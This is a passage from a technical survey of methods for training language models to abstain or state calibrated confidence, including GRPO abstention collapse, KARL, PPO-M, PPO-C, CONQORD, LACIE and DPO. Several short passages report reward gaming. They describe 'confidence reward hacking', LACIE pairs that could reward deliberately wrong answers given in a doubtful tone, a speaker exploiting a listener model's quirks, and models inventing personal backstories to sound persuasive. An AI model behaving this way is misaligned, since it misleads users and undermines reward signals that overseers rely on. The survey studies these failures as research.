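On MATH, where the model has to write out an answer, Granite had the opposite problem. It almost never abstained before training, so GRPO had no abstentions to reward. After training with a reward of −0.25 it still never abstained, though its right answers rose from 50% to 66%. To introduce abstention, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on MedMCQA examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning on MATH with a reward of −0.5, it abstained on 39% of the problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, its error rate was 8 points lower, but its share of right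 answers was 31 points lower.

### Collapse into constant abstention

Gao and colleagues call this kind of failure the abstention trap. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the three-level reward on Natural Questions, without retrieved documents. Abstention rose quickly while accuracy fell, and with 64 questions per batch the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

They attribute the collapse to the mix of groups early in training. The most common kind of group that affected abstention contained only errors and abstentions. These groups always push the model toward abstaining, as the first group in the earlier table does. The model can therefore learn to abstain before it has had much chance to learn better answers.

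A general habit of abstaining would do little harm if the model kept it to hard questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how it can spread to easy ones and why it is hard to undo. Suppose a model answers with probability s = σ(v), where training adjusts v. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is s(2p − 1), and its derivative with respect to v is

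s(1 − s)(2p − 1).

The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. A model that rarely answers therefore gets almost no push toward answering an easy question.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but it may not prevent this. The pull of the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty is proportional to s(1 − s)(v − v₀), where v₀ is the original value of v, so it also fades as s(1 − s) approaches zero.

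If each question had its own v, easy questions would still end up on the right side of the threshold. In a real model, the same weights affect all questions, so errors on hard ones can lower v for easy ones too. Che and colleagues' theory predicts a collapse only if the model would lose points on average by answering every question.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions, using a training mix that met this condition. Each response had to begin with one of two tokens, one leading to an answer and the other to a refusal, so they could read off the exact probability of answering. On 500 held-out questions that the model was good at, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions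 only, the median stayed at 1.000. Both results held in all three repetitions.

In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, then abstained on almost every question for about 6,000 updates before it started answering again. Most developers would have stopped training long before then. The average reward would have given them little warning of the collapse, because a negative average rises toward zero as the model abstains more.

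The condition in the theory may explain why TruthRL did not collapse on CRAG with retrieved documents, where untrained Llama-3.1-8B gave slightly more right answers than wrong ones (48.8% and 43.5%). On Natural Questions in Gao and colleagues' setting, it gave 38.7% right answers and 55.3% wrong ones. However, starting with more wrong answers than right ones does not always lead to collapse. The model also started that way on CRAG without documents, yet it still answered 55% of the questions after TruthRL training.

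Improvement during training can also keep a model from collapsing into abstention. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with different penalties for wrong answers. The model was right 70% of the time, and at that accuracy, answering everything loses points if the penalty exceeds about 2.3. Both runs with a penalty of about 9 stopped answering, but the single run with a penalty of about 3 kept answering. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to the model becoming accurate enough to gain points from answering before its attempts had died out.

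Standard GRPO can also change the effective penalty when answers are rare. If seven responses in a group of eight abstain and one answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives the answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues point out that every penalty then acts like a penalty of 1, with a threshold of one half. The three-level reward already has that threshold, so this distortion only affects rewards with other penalties.

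### KARL's remedy

KARL bases the reward for abstaining on whether any response in the group is correct. If at least one is, an abstention earns −1, the same as an error. If none is, it earns 1. Unlike TruthRL's bonus for unknown questions, this reward adjusts to what the model can answer as it learns.

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a two-level reward. Under this reward, groups without a correct answer have no effect, so the model can improve its answers without being pushed to abstain. The other half of the questions use KARL's reward so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward. The table shows results on Natural Questions.

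| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: right | Abstained | Wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Two-level reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Three-level reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

Models trained with KARL gave more right answers than those trained with the three-level reward, but also more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues prefer KARL because their reliability score penalizes models that abstain a lot. On Wei and colleagues' measure, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, KARL scores slightly higher for Llama (26.0 against 23.4) and lower for Qwen (2.1 against 6.8).

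Much of the difference comes from a lower threshold for abstaining. If the other seven responses in a group are all attempts, each with a chance p of being right, an abstention earns 1 with probability (1 − p)⁷, while another attempt earns 1 with probability p. Abstaining is better only if p is below about 20%, compared with 50% for the three-level reward. In a group of four, the threshold is about 32%, and the Llama model trained with groups of that size abstained more, on 57% of the questions.

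If most of the other responses are abstentions, the threshold rises, because fewer attempts could produce a right answer. KARL's reward could therefore also trap a model in abstention, which makes the first stage important. When Gao and colleagues skipped it, Llama's share of right answers fell from 42.7% to 36.0%. When they used only the two-level reward in the first stage, abstention disappeared and never came back. The method also failed to teach abstention on easy training questions, where almost every group contained a right answer.

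### What an abstention leaves out

An abstention carries much less information than a stated probability, because it shows only that the model's confidence is below the threshold. On CRAG with retrieved documents, TruthRL's Llama model was right on about 74% of the questions it answered. A user who needs 90% reliability cannot tell from the responses which of those answers to keep, and the model withholds 40% guesses that other users would be willing to check.

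Wei and colleagues argue that methods such as RLCR solve a different problem, because even a perfectly calibrated model will give wrong answers if it always answers. But a program can withhold answers with low stated confidence. Abstention has the advantage that it needs no such program and nobody has to interpret a confidence score.

Abstaining also means the model learns less from training, because an answer it doesn't give can't be checked. Che and colleagues therefore recommend that a model answer every question during training and abstain only after training, when its confidence is too low. Their reward is like RLCR's but gives twice the weight to correctness.

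With the same mix of questions that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering, accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The share of questions on which confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. A small linear classifier computed this confidence from the model's internal activations, so the experiment supports separating confidence from the decision to answer, but it did not test confidence the model states in writing.

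## Reward models that score confidence as well as answers

Calibration rewards usually need a program or an answer key to check each answer. Most conversation, advice and writing has neither, so developers train on a reward model's score instead. If a response ends with a stated confidence, that number also affects the score, even though the reward model's training data may not have included any stated confidences.

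Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) number to each response. The table shows how often three models scored the first option above the second. Tulu 2 is a DPO model, so its score is the implicit reward.

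| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response: high over low confidence | 97% | 60% | 97% |
| Worse response: high over low confidence | 87% | 59% | 94% |
| Worse response with high confidence over better response with low | 59% | 36% | 52% |
| Worse response over better, no confidence stated | 8% | 25% | 17% |

All 15 reward models that Leng and colleagues tested scored high confidence above low confidence on both better and worse responses, whereas a useful reward model would score low confidence higher on the worse ones. This bias raised ArmoRM's error rate from 8% to 59%. Without the instruction to state a confidence, the bias was usually weaker, but 13 of the 15 models still scored high confidence higher on the worse responses.

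*The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes the bias toward confident answers to the people who compare responses, arguing that they mark down hedging and admissions of uncertainty, but it offers no experiment. Preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidences, so reward models' bias toward high ones may be a side effect of a bias toward assured wording.

Leng and colleagues also compared public models before and after preference training and found that stated confidences clustered near the top of the scale afterwards. The wider evidence is mixed. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that preference training amplifies overconfidence, but it also cites a 2023 finding that stated confidences became better calibrated after such training.

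### PPO-M: retraining the reward model

The first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before using it in PPO. Leng and colleagues took preference pairs from 12 public datasets, about 2,500 from each, and made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of every response. Writing R for the reward model's score, the loss for each pair is

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high)).

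Each term in the loss compares the same response at high and low stated confidence, so the loss doesn't train the model to rank different answers. PPO-M therefore starts from a reward model that already ranks them. Retraining the OpenRLHF model barely changed this ability. Without stated confidences, it picked the better response 83% of the time before retraining and 82% after. The share of worse responses that it scored higher when they stated high confidence fell from 94% to 38%. For better responses, where favoring high confidence is useful, the share also fell, from 97% to 64%.

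The loss trains the reward model to prefer high or low confidence, but not to judge how high or low it should be. If responses of a certain kind are the better one in their pair with probability p, the loss is lowest when R(high) − R(low) = log(p/(1 − p)), which is positive whenever p exceeds one half. Because the numbers within each range are random, the loss does not distinguish a confidence of 7 from one of 10, and the numbers 4 to 6 never appear.

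### PPO-C: adjusting the reward during training

The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. A program removes the confidence from the response, and the reward model scores what remains. Call this score r, let s be the stated confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1, and let m be a running average of scores. After each batch, m moves a tenth of the way toward the batch's average. The reward is

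r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

which simplifies to m + 2s(r − m). The confidence is thus the size of a bet that the response will score above the running average.

For example, if m is 1, a response that scores 3 earns 5 at full confidence, 3 at 50% and 1 at zero. A response that scores −1 earns −3, −1 and 1 at the same confidence levels. The reward is linear in s, so a model does best by stating full confidence if it expects an above-average score and zero confidence otherwise. Like the linear score discussed earlier, this reward is not a proper scoring rule.

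At zero confidence, every response earns m, so the model has no incentive to answer well. Leng and colleagues limited this risk by asking for a confidence score in only a quarter of the single-turn training prompts.

### Results on six datasets

Leng and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 20,000 prompts. They tested the models on school math, science, common sense, counting objects, professional exam questions and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table shows averages across these six tests for step-by-step answers.

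| Method | Llama accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mistral accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 58% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary PPO | 64% | 0.30 | 0.58 | 63% | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 64% | 0.35 | 0.54 | 64% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| PPO-M | 66% | 0.26 | 0.57 | 63% | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| PPO-C | 66% | 0.21 | 0.58 | 64% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The third row shows the effect of the biased reward model when the training prompts ask for a confidence. Llama became more overconfident than under ordinary PPO. On the counting task, its ECE equaled its error rate and its AUROC was exactly 0.5, as they would be if it stated 10 out of 10 every time. Mistral hardly changed. Ordinary PPO, with no confidence prompts, did not raise average ECE for either model, so the bias seems to hurt calibration mainly when training rewards stated confidences directly.

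Both remedies lowered ECE without lowering average accuracy, but AUROC stayed close to chance. Much of the gain came from lowering confidence in general. On TruthfulQA, for example, Llama's most common confidence score fell from 10 under ordinary PPO to 9 under PPO-M. If Llama with PPO-M was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives an average confidence of about 92% on science questions, where it was right 88% of the time, and about 88% on professional questions, where it was right 44% of the time.

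PPO-M and PPO-C scored close to ordinary PPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. For Llama, the scores were 8.05 with PPO-M, 7.87 with PPO-C and 8.00 with ordinary PPO. Combining the two methods worked no better than using one.

Leng and colleagues also added PPO-M's loss to DPO. For Mistral, average ECE on step-by-step answers fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66, a larger improvement than with PPO. But ordinary DPO on the same extra pairs, without confidences, already lowered ECE to 0.24. For Llama, the extra pairs alone made no difference, and the added loss lowered ECE from 0.35 to 0.26.

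### Ranking confidence by quality

A few months earlier, Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When to Trust LLMs*, had trained a reward model on similar pairs. They marked a response as preferred if it was good and had high confidence, or if it was bad and had low confidence. ECE fell, but so did accuracy. They suspect a form of confidence reward hacking, since a bad response with low confidence got the same label as a good response with high confidence.

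Their solution, CONQORD, uses a reward model that scores only quality and adds a term for the order of the confidences. If response i has quality score Rᵢ and confidence cᵢ, its reward is

Rᵢ + α Σⱼ (cᵢ − cⱼ)(Rᵢ − Rⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other responses and α is 0.4. A pair adds to the reward if the better response has the higher confidence and subtracts from it if the order is reversed.

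As with PPO-C, the reward is linear in confidence, so it is highest at full confidence for responses that score above the average and at zero confidence for those that score below it. It also depends only on differences between confidences. Two responses at 20% and 30% earn the same rewards as they would at 80% and 90%, so the reward does not push the model toward the right overall level of confidence.

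The order term can also reward bad answers. If the sum covers a whole training batch of 32 responses, a response whose confidence is more than about 0.08 below the batch average receives a higher reward if its answer scores lower.

Tao and colleagues tested CONQORD on TruthfulQA and Natural Questions. The table also gives the correlation between confidence and answer quality after training, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

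| Model | TruthfulQA: ECE before | After | Correlation | Natural Questions: ECE before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.633 | 0.186 | 0.11 | 0.459 | 0.227 | 0.18 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.40 | 0.359 | 0.237 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.338 | 0.023 | 0.15 | 0.226 | 0.028 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.589 | 0.494 | 0.10 | 0.389 | 0.292 | 0.10 |

Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in every case except Zephyr on TruthfulQA, where it fell from 42% to 37%. ECE fell in every case, but most of the correlations are weak. Mistral's ECE of 0.023 is excellent, but the reward does not set the level of confidence, so such a close match between confidence and accuracy may be partly luck.

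One of Tao and colleagues' examples shows how training pushes confidence toward extremes. The model wrongly answered both before and after training that people must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing, but its confidence dropped from 0.9 to 0.0.

### Why a preference score is not a probability of being correct

PPO-M, PPO-C and CONQORD all encourage confidence in responses that people are likely to prefer, which are not always the ones likely to be right. Exactly one response in every preference pair is preferred, so accurate estimates of each response's chance of being preferred must average 50%, whether the model that wrote the responses is right 10% or 90% of the time.

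PPO-M's loss favors high confidence in the better response even when both are wrong, and low confidence in the worse one even when both are right. Leng and colleagues knew of this problem and, where the datasets had quality scores, kept only pairs whose scores were far apart. In math pairs with close scores, both solutions often reached the same answer.

People also judge responses on more than correctness. One response that RewardBench labels as worse sensibly advises washing and waxing the outside of a car and vacuuming the inside. A model could reasonably be confident in this advice, but the test counts low confidence as correct because another response was better.

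Scores for different prompts are not comparable either, because the Bradley-Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt. A chemistry answer that scores 2 may be no better than a poem that scores 1. PPO-C still compares every score with one running average, and CONQORD compares responses across prompts.

A developer could convert scores into probabilities by checking how often responses with each score are correct. But this requires a sample of questions with known answers, which these methods are designed to avoid needing.

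### A later comparison on TriviaQA

Bani-Harouni and colleagues included both of Leng and colleagues' remedies when they tested Rewarding Doubt, their method based on the logarithmic score.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained prompt | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.326 | 0.527 | 57.5% |
| PPO-C | 0.361 | 0.544 | 52.6% |

PPO-M barely improved ECE, PPO-C made it slightly worse, and both had lower AUROC than the untrained prompt. Adding ECE to accuracy again gives a rough estimate of average confidence: 98% for the untrained prompt, 90% for PPO-M and 89% for PPO-C. Accuracy was also lower, by 6 points with PPO-M and 11 with PPO-C, so the gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed.

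The lower accuracy may come from a different starting model. Leng and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3-8B without preference training, while Bani-Harouni and colleagues used Meta's Instruct version for their own method. Bani-Harouni and colleagues do not describe how they ran PPO-M and PPO-C. If they followed the original setup, the table compares different starting models as well as different training methods.

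The results also contradict each other less than they seem to. Leng and colleagues measured improvement over PPO with the same reward model, and their models remained badly overconfident on hard questions: with PPO-M, Llama's ECE was 0.43 on both TruthfulQA and the professional questions. A model that reports around 90% confidence looks well calibrated on easy science questions but badly calibrated on trivia that it gets right 58% of the time. Rewarding Doubt's ECE was much lower, at 0.023, partly because it trained on TriviaQA questions with known answers, while PPO-M and PPO-C trained on general prompts.

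The model may also have stated low confidence too rarely for training to reinforce it. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning explores too little when a model's initial confidences fall in a narrow range. Their method, CalibSFT, first trains the model to state confidences based on its own repeated attempts, which widens that range. This improved both calibration and discrimination with several reinforcement learning methods across 16 benchmarks. CalibSFT could help PPO-M and PPO-C explore, but it would not change what their rewards favor.

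Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest extending their method to tasks without an answer key by letting a language model or a preference-trained reward model judge correctness. The scoring rule would still be proper, but it would train the model's stated confidence to predict the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

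## Preference pairs built from a model's own uncertainty

Human preferences are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. A developer can instead ask a model the same question many times, measure how often it answers correctly, and build preference pairs from the results. If the model is reliable on a question, the developer ranks its answer above a refusal. If it is unreliable, the developer ranks a refusal or a hedged answer above a confident one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs. RLKF, described earlier, used similar pairs to train a reward model instead.

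### From ten samples to a pair

Suppose a model is asked ten times which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from Coolio's song "Gangsta's Paradise". It gives the right answer, *Dangerous Minds*, six times, *Batman Returns* three times and *Scarface* once, so its estimated chance of being right is 60%. The resulting preference pair depends on the developer's rule.

| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response |
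|---|---|---|
| Answer only if all ten samples are right | "I don't know" | "Batman Returns" |
| Answer if at least half are right | "Dangerous Minds" | "I don't know" |
| Answer if at least half agree (no answer key) | "Dangerous Minds" | "I don't know" |
| State the share that is right | "Dangerous Minds, 60% sure" | "Dangerous Minds, 95% sure" |

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, applied the first rule to Llama-2-7b-chat with questions from TriviaQA. They first fine-tuned the model on half of the questions, training it to give one of its own right answers if all ten of its samples were right and a fixed refusal sentence otherwise. They then built the preference pairs from the fine-tuned model's responses to the other half. DPO alone sometimes left the model unable to write the refusal sentence accurately, so they also kept fine-tuning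 it on the preferred responses.

Requiring ten right answers out of ten is strict. If each answer has probability p of being right, a question passes with probability p¹⁰, which exceeds one half only when p is above about 93%. A penalty of about 14 for a wrong answer implies the same threshold. The model therefore learns to refuse many questions that it would get right nine times in ten.

Cheng and colleagues counted a response as a success if it answered correctly or refused a question marked as unknown. The success rate was 67% when they only told the model to refuse questions it couldn't answer, 75% after fine-tuning and 78% after DPO. Fine-tuning alone made the model refuse too often, and DPO partly corrected this because some of its preference pairs have a refusal as the rejected response.

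### Agreement without an answer key

An earlier method has no refusals. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had models write short biographies and answers to medical questions, and preferred whichever of two responses had the more reliable facts. GPT-3.5 first split each response into single claims. In one version, a program checked the claims against Wikipedia. In the other, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one.

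The table shows the average number of right and wrong facts per response.

| Model and task | Before DPO: right | Wrong | Wikipedia pairs: right | Wrong | Agreement pairs: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 | 12.2 | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Llama 1, medical | 10.8 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 | 5.2 | 17.1 | 2.0 | 11.3 | 2.1 |
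| Llama 2, medical | 11.8 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training on the Wikipedia pairs reduced errors and added correct facts in all four cases. Human fact-checkers confirmed the improvement for Llama 1, finding that 85% of the facts in its biographies were correct, up from 58%. Training on the agreement pairs reduced errors in biographies by about as much but also removed correct facts, and it increased errors in Llama 1's medical answers.

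Agreement is a weaker signal partly because a model can make the same mistake 20 times. If six of the ten samples in the trivia example had said *Batman Returns*, the agreement rule would have preferred that answer to a refusal. Tian and colleagues' score also measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether its answers agree with the claim. If 18 of 20 samples give Paris as someone's birthplace, a biography that says London gets the same 0.9 for that claim as one that says Paris. The pairs therefore favor writing about subjects on which the model is consistent more than they favor choosing the more likely fact.

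### Overwriting the stated confidence

The probability a model assigns to its answer takes less computation to obtain than repeated samples. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) uses this probability to build preference pairs for multiple-choice questions. The rejected response is the model's original one, and the preferred response is a copy in which the probability of the answer token replaces the stated confidence. The goal is for the model's stated confidence to match its token probability, whether or not either matches accuracy.

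Training narrowed the average gap between stated confidence and token probability for only one of three models. The gap fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, but rose from 23 to 49 for Mistral-7B and from 39 to 44 for Llama-3.2-3B. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Gemma's improvement came partly from a collapse toward high numbers, since its stated confidence and token probability were both mostly above 90% before training.

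Accuracy also changed a lot. Mistral's fell from 33% to 21% on TruthfulQA, while Llama's rose from 47% to 64% on a set of science questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that wrong answers in the preferred responses could lower accuracy. However, the preferred and rejected responses in each pair contain the same answer. If the answer comes before the confidence, its probability cancels out of the DPO loss, so training could only affect accuracy indirectly, by changing weights that the model uses to produce both the answer and the confidence.

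### LACIE: pairs judged by a listener

People also judge confidence by tone, detail and phrases such as "I'm fairly sure". *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models to use these cues properly by adding a second model, the listener, which accepts or rejects each answer.

The speaker, Mistral-7B, gave ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions, with an instruction to convey its confidence. A program then blanked out the answer in each response. Without this step, the listener, another copy of Mistral-7B, accepted most answers that it would have given itself. The listener had to decide whether to accept each answer from the phrasing alone, as if it had no knowledge of the world. A response counted as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above 0.66, the median.

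Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ranked the four possible outcomes as follows:

- Best: a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong answer that it rejects.
- Middle: a right answer that it rejects.
- Worst: a wrong answer that it accepts.

This ranking yields five kinds of pairs. The researchers used 2,757 of each, 13,785 in total, to train three models with DPO. They also trained each model on pairs ranked only by correctness, with a right answer above a wrong one. The table shows results on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, with AUROC and ECE calculated from the listener's probability of accepting each answer.

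| Model and training | AUROC | ECE | Abstained | Right, all questions | Right, when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.54 | 0.15 | 1% | 55% | 59% |
| Correctness pairs | 0.58 | 0.16 | 9% | 56% | 61% |
| LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 25% | 45% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 0.57 | 0.19 | 13% | 49% | 56% |
| Correctness pairs | 0.63 | 0.24 | 10% | 58% | 64% |
| LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 35% | 39% | 61% |
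| Llama-3-70B, untrained | 0.53 | 0.27 | 13% | 58% | 66% |
| Correctness pairs | 0.65 | 0.21 | 12% | 68% | 78% |
| LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 33% | 46% | 69% |

LACIE made the listener much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also led the models to abstain on a quarter to a third of the questions, although none of the training pairs contained an abstention. Before training, Mistral was right on 33% of the questions it later abstained on and 62% of the others. For Llama-3-70B the figures were 47% and 64%, so nearly half of its abstentions were on questions it had previously answered correctly. ECE excludes abstentions. AUROC probably includes them, in which case part of its rise comes from "I don't know" replies, which count as wrong answers that the listener rejects.

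In one of the five kinds of pairs, the listener rejects both answers, and the wrong answer is preferred to the right one. This breaks the safety condition in Tan and colleagues' theorem, which requires a right answer to earn at least as much reward as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. A model could match these preferences by giving deliberately wrong answers in a doubtful tone. The models did not drift that way, perhaps because two of the other four kinds of pairs favor a right answer over a wrong one. Their accuracy on the questions they answered never fell below the untrained level.

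The listener in the test was the same model as in training, so the speaker could have learned to exploit its quirks. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore ran a study with five people recruited online. Participants saw Mistral-7B's answers to 100 questions, from before and after training, and accepted or rejected each one. The answers were presented as coming from a teammate in a trivia game. The researchers left out cases where the participant already knew the answer.

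| Model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 | 32 of 42 |
| After LACIE | 30 of 37 | 17 of 41 |

After the model was trained, people accepted about half as many of its wrong answers and almost as many of its right ones. The drop in accepted wrong answers was statistically significant, though the study was small.

On TruthfulQA, which was not used in training, a judge model rated 55% of Mistral's responses truthful after LACIE, compared with 27% before training and 39% after training on correctness pairs. The share of informative responses fell from 99% to 90%, partly because "I don't know" counts as uninformative.

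The trained model hedged more when it was wrong and added more detail when it was right. Its tone could also be rude, as when it explained one correct answer with "Pearl Harbor. Duh." A more serious concern is that the pairs reward persuasive detail alongside a right answer, whether or not the detail is true. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had noticed that models often invent personal backstories to support their answers.

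Bani-Harouni and colleagues point out that LACIE aligns a model's confidence with how a listener interprets its cues, rather than calibrating a stated number against facts.

### ORCE: pairs judged by ranking

*ORCE* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) returns to numerical confidence. Like Rewarding Doubt, it fixes the answer first and then trains only the confidence. It estimates the chance of being right from several sampled responses and encourages higher confidence where that chance is higher. Li, Hu and colleagues report better calibration and error detection, with accuracy largely unchanged.

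*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) describes how ORCE chooses its DPO pairs. A separate model outputs the confidence, and the preferred confidence in each pair is the one that contributes more to the Spearman correlation between confidence and success rate across questions. This correlation depends only on how the questions rank by confidence and by success rate, and equals 1 if the two rankings are identical.

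Suppose four questions have success rates of 90%, 60%, 30% and 10%, and the model states confidences of 95%, 70% and 20% for the first, second and fourth. If it states 80% for the third, the second and third are in the wrong order and the rank correlation is 0.8. If it states 40%, the correlation is 1, so 40% is the preferred response. But any number between 20% and 70% would also give a correlation of 1, so ranking alone does not bring the confidence down to 30%.

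Rodriguez and Rohrbach object that one prediction has little effect on a correlation computed over a whole set. With 100 questions, swapping two adjacent predictions in the ranking changes the correlation by only about 0.00001. They adapted ORCE's ranking reward to GRPO, and it was worse than RLCR at selecting reliable answers in all four of their comparisons using Qwen2.5-7B. The objection may matter less for ORCE itself, because a DPO pair records only which confidence is better, not by how much.

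### Stale labels and lost detail

The preference pairs stay fixed while training changes how often the model is right. If a model's success rate on the Coolio question rises from 60% to 95%, the first rule's pair still trains it to refuse. Cheng and colleagues' labels were already slightly out of date when DPO began, because they came from the model before fine-tuning. TruthRL's bonus for abstaining on "unknown" questions had the same weakness.

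Rodriguez and Rohrbach's experiments show how harmful old data can be, although they used GRPO, not DPO. Their reward compares each answer's confidence with that of other recent answers. When it used 384 answers from the current model, the trained model could answer 42% of math questions while keeping errors to 5%. With the latest 5,000 answers, many from earlier versions of the model, that share was zero. With 2,304 current answers it was still 29%, so the size of the set does not explain the drop to zero.

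A developer can reduce staleness by building new pairs during training. *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs DPO in repeated rounds to align token probabilities with the correctness of each reasoning step. For pairs based on repeated answers, each new round would require sampling answers to every question again.

Pairs also discard much of the information in the samples. Cheng and colleagues' rule gives a question with nine right answers out of ten the same kind of pair as a question with none. They tried to recover the lost detail by labeling the data at ten thresholds and fine-tuning a model on all of it, with the threshold stated in the prompt. A user could then choose how cautious the model should be. The samples are also noisy. With ten answers and a true success rate of 60%, the estimated rate has a standard error of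 about 15 percentage points.

Even an exact success rate describes the question rather than a particular answer. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a model will solve a question, before it starts reasoning, from the chance that the answer it has produced is right. It argues that the two need different training targets. In the trivia example, *Dangerous Minds* and *Batman Returns* would both be labeled 60%. A model trained on such labels could be well calibrated overall without indicating which of its answers to the same question is better.

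### Why DPO exaggerates

Suppose the labels are accurate and fresh. A model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question, and the pairs prefer "I'm sure" when its answer is right and "I'm not sure" when it is wrong. "I'm sure" then wins 60% of the pairs. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of the two phrases differ by log(0.6/0.4). Since the implicit reward is β times the logarithm of a probability ratio, this means

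π(sure)/π(not sure) = π₀(sure)/π₀(not sure) × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

If β is 0.1, the last factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used both phrases equally often before training would say "I'm sure" 98% of the time afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses would settle at 60%, because it minimizes a logarithmic loss, which is a proper score for the probabilities of the phrases. DPO's loss is a proper score only for predicting which response wins a pair. If the same response wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the model shifts further toward that response.

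Experiments with pairs that simply prefer right answers support the same conclusion. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in several ways. Fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The experiments used a β of 0.05, which raises the exponent in the formula to 20. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model checking its own work flagged 68% of its errors before DPO but only about 45% afterwards.

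In *CATTO*, Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026) add a separate calibration term for the probabilities of individual tokens. They report an ECE 2.2% to 7.6% lower than with DPO on familiar data and 1.5% to 10.4% lower on new data. When a model states its confidence as a number, a reward can score that number directly. *LoVeC* (2025) compares this approach with DPO on long texts, using GPT-4o to help build the DPO pairs. GRPO, with a reward for matching confidence to factual accuracy, gave more orderly probabilities to neighboring confidence scores than DPO did. It needed more computation during training, but DPO needed carefully prepared pairs that were costly to build.

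## Two other meanings of calibration in preference optimization

Cal-DPO calibrates the size of DPO's implicit rewards, while sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) calibrates the order in which a model's probabilities rank its responses. Neither preference method deals with confidence, so a model can be calibrated in both senses and still be badly overconfident.

### The size of implicit rewards

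The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. It is 0.127 when those rewards are 5 and 3, and also when they are −1 and −3, even though in the second case both responses have become less likely than they were before training.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this problem likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses become less likely even as the loss steadily falls. The lost probability can go to bad responses. In experiments with one-token responses, when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds displacement on both training and test prompts, and attributes it partly to pairs of very similar responses.

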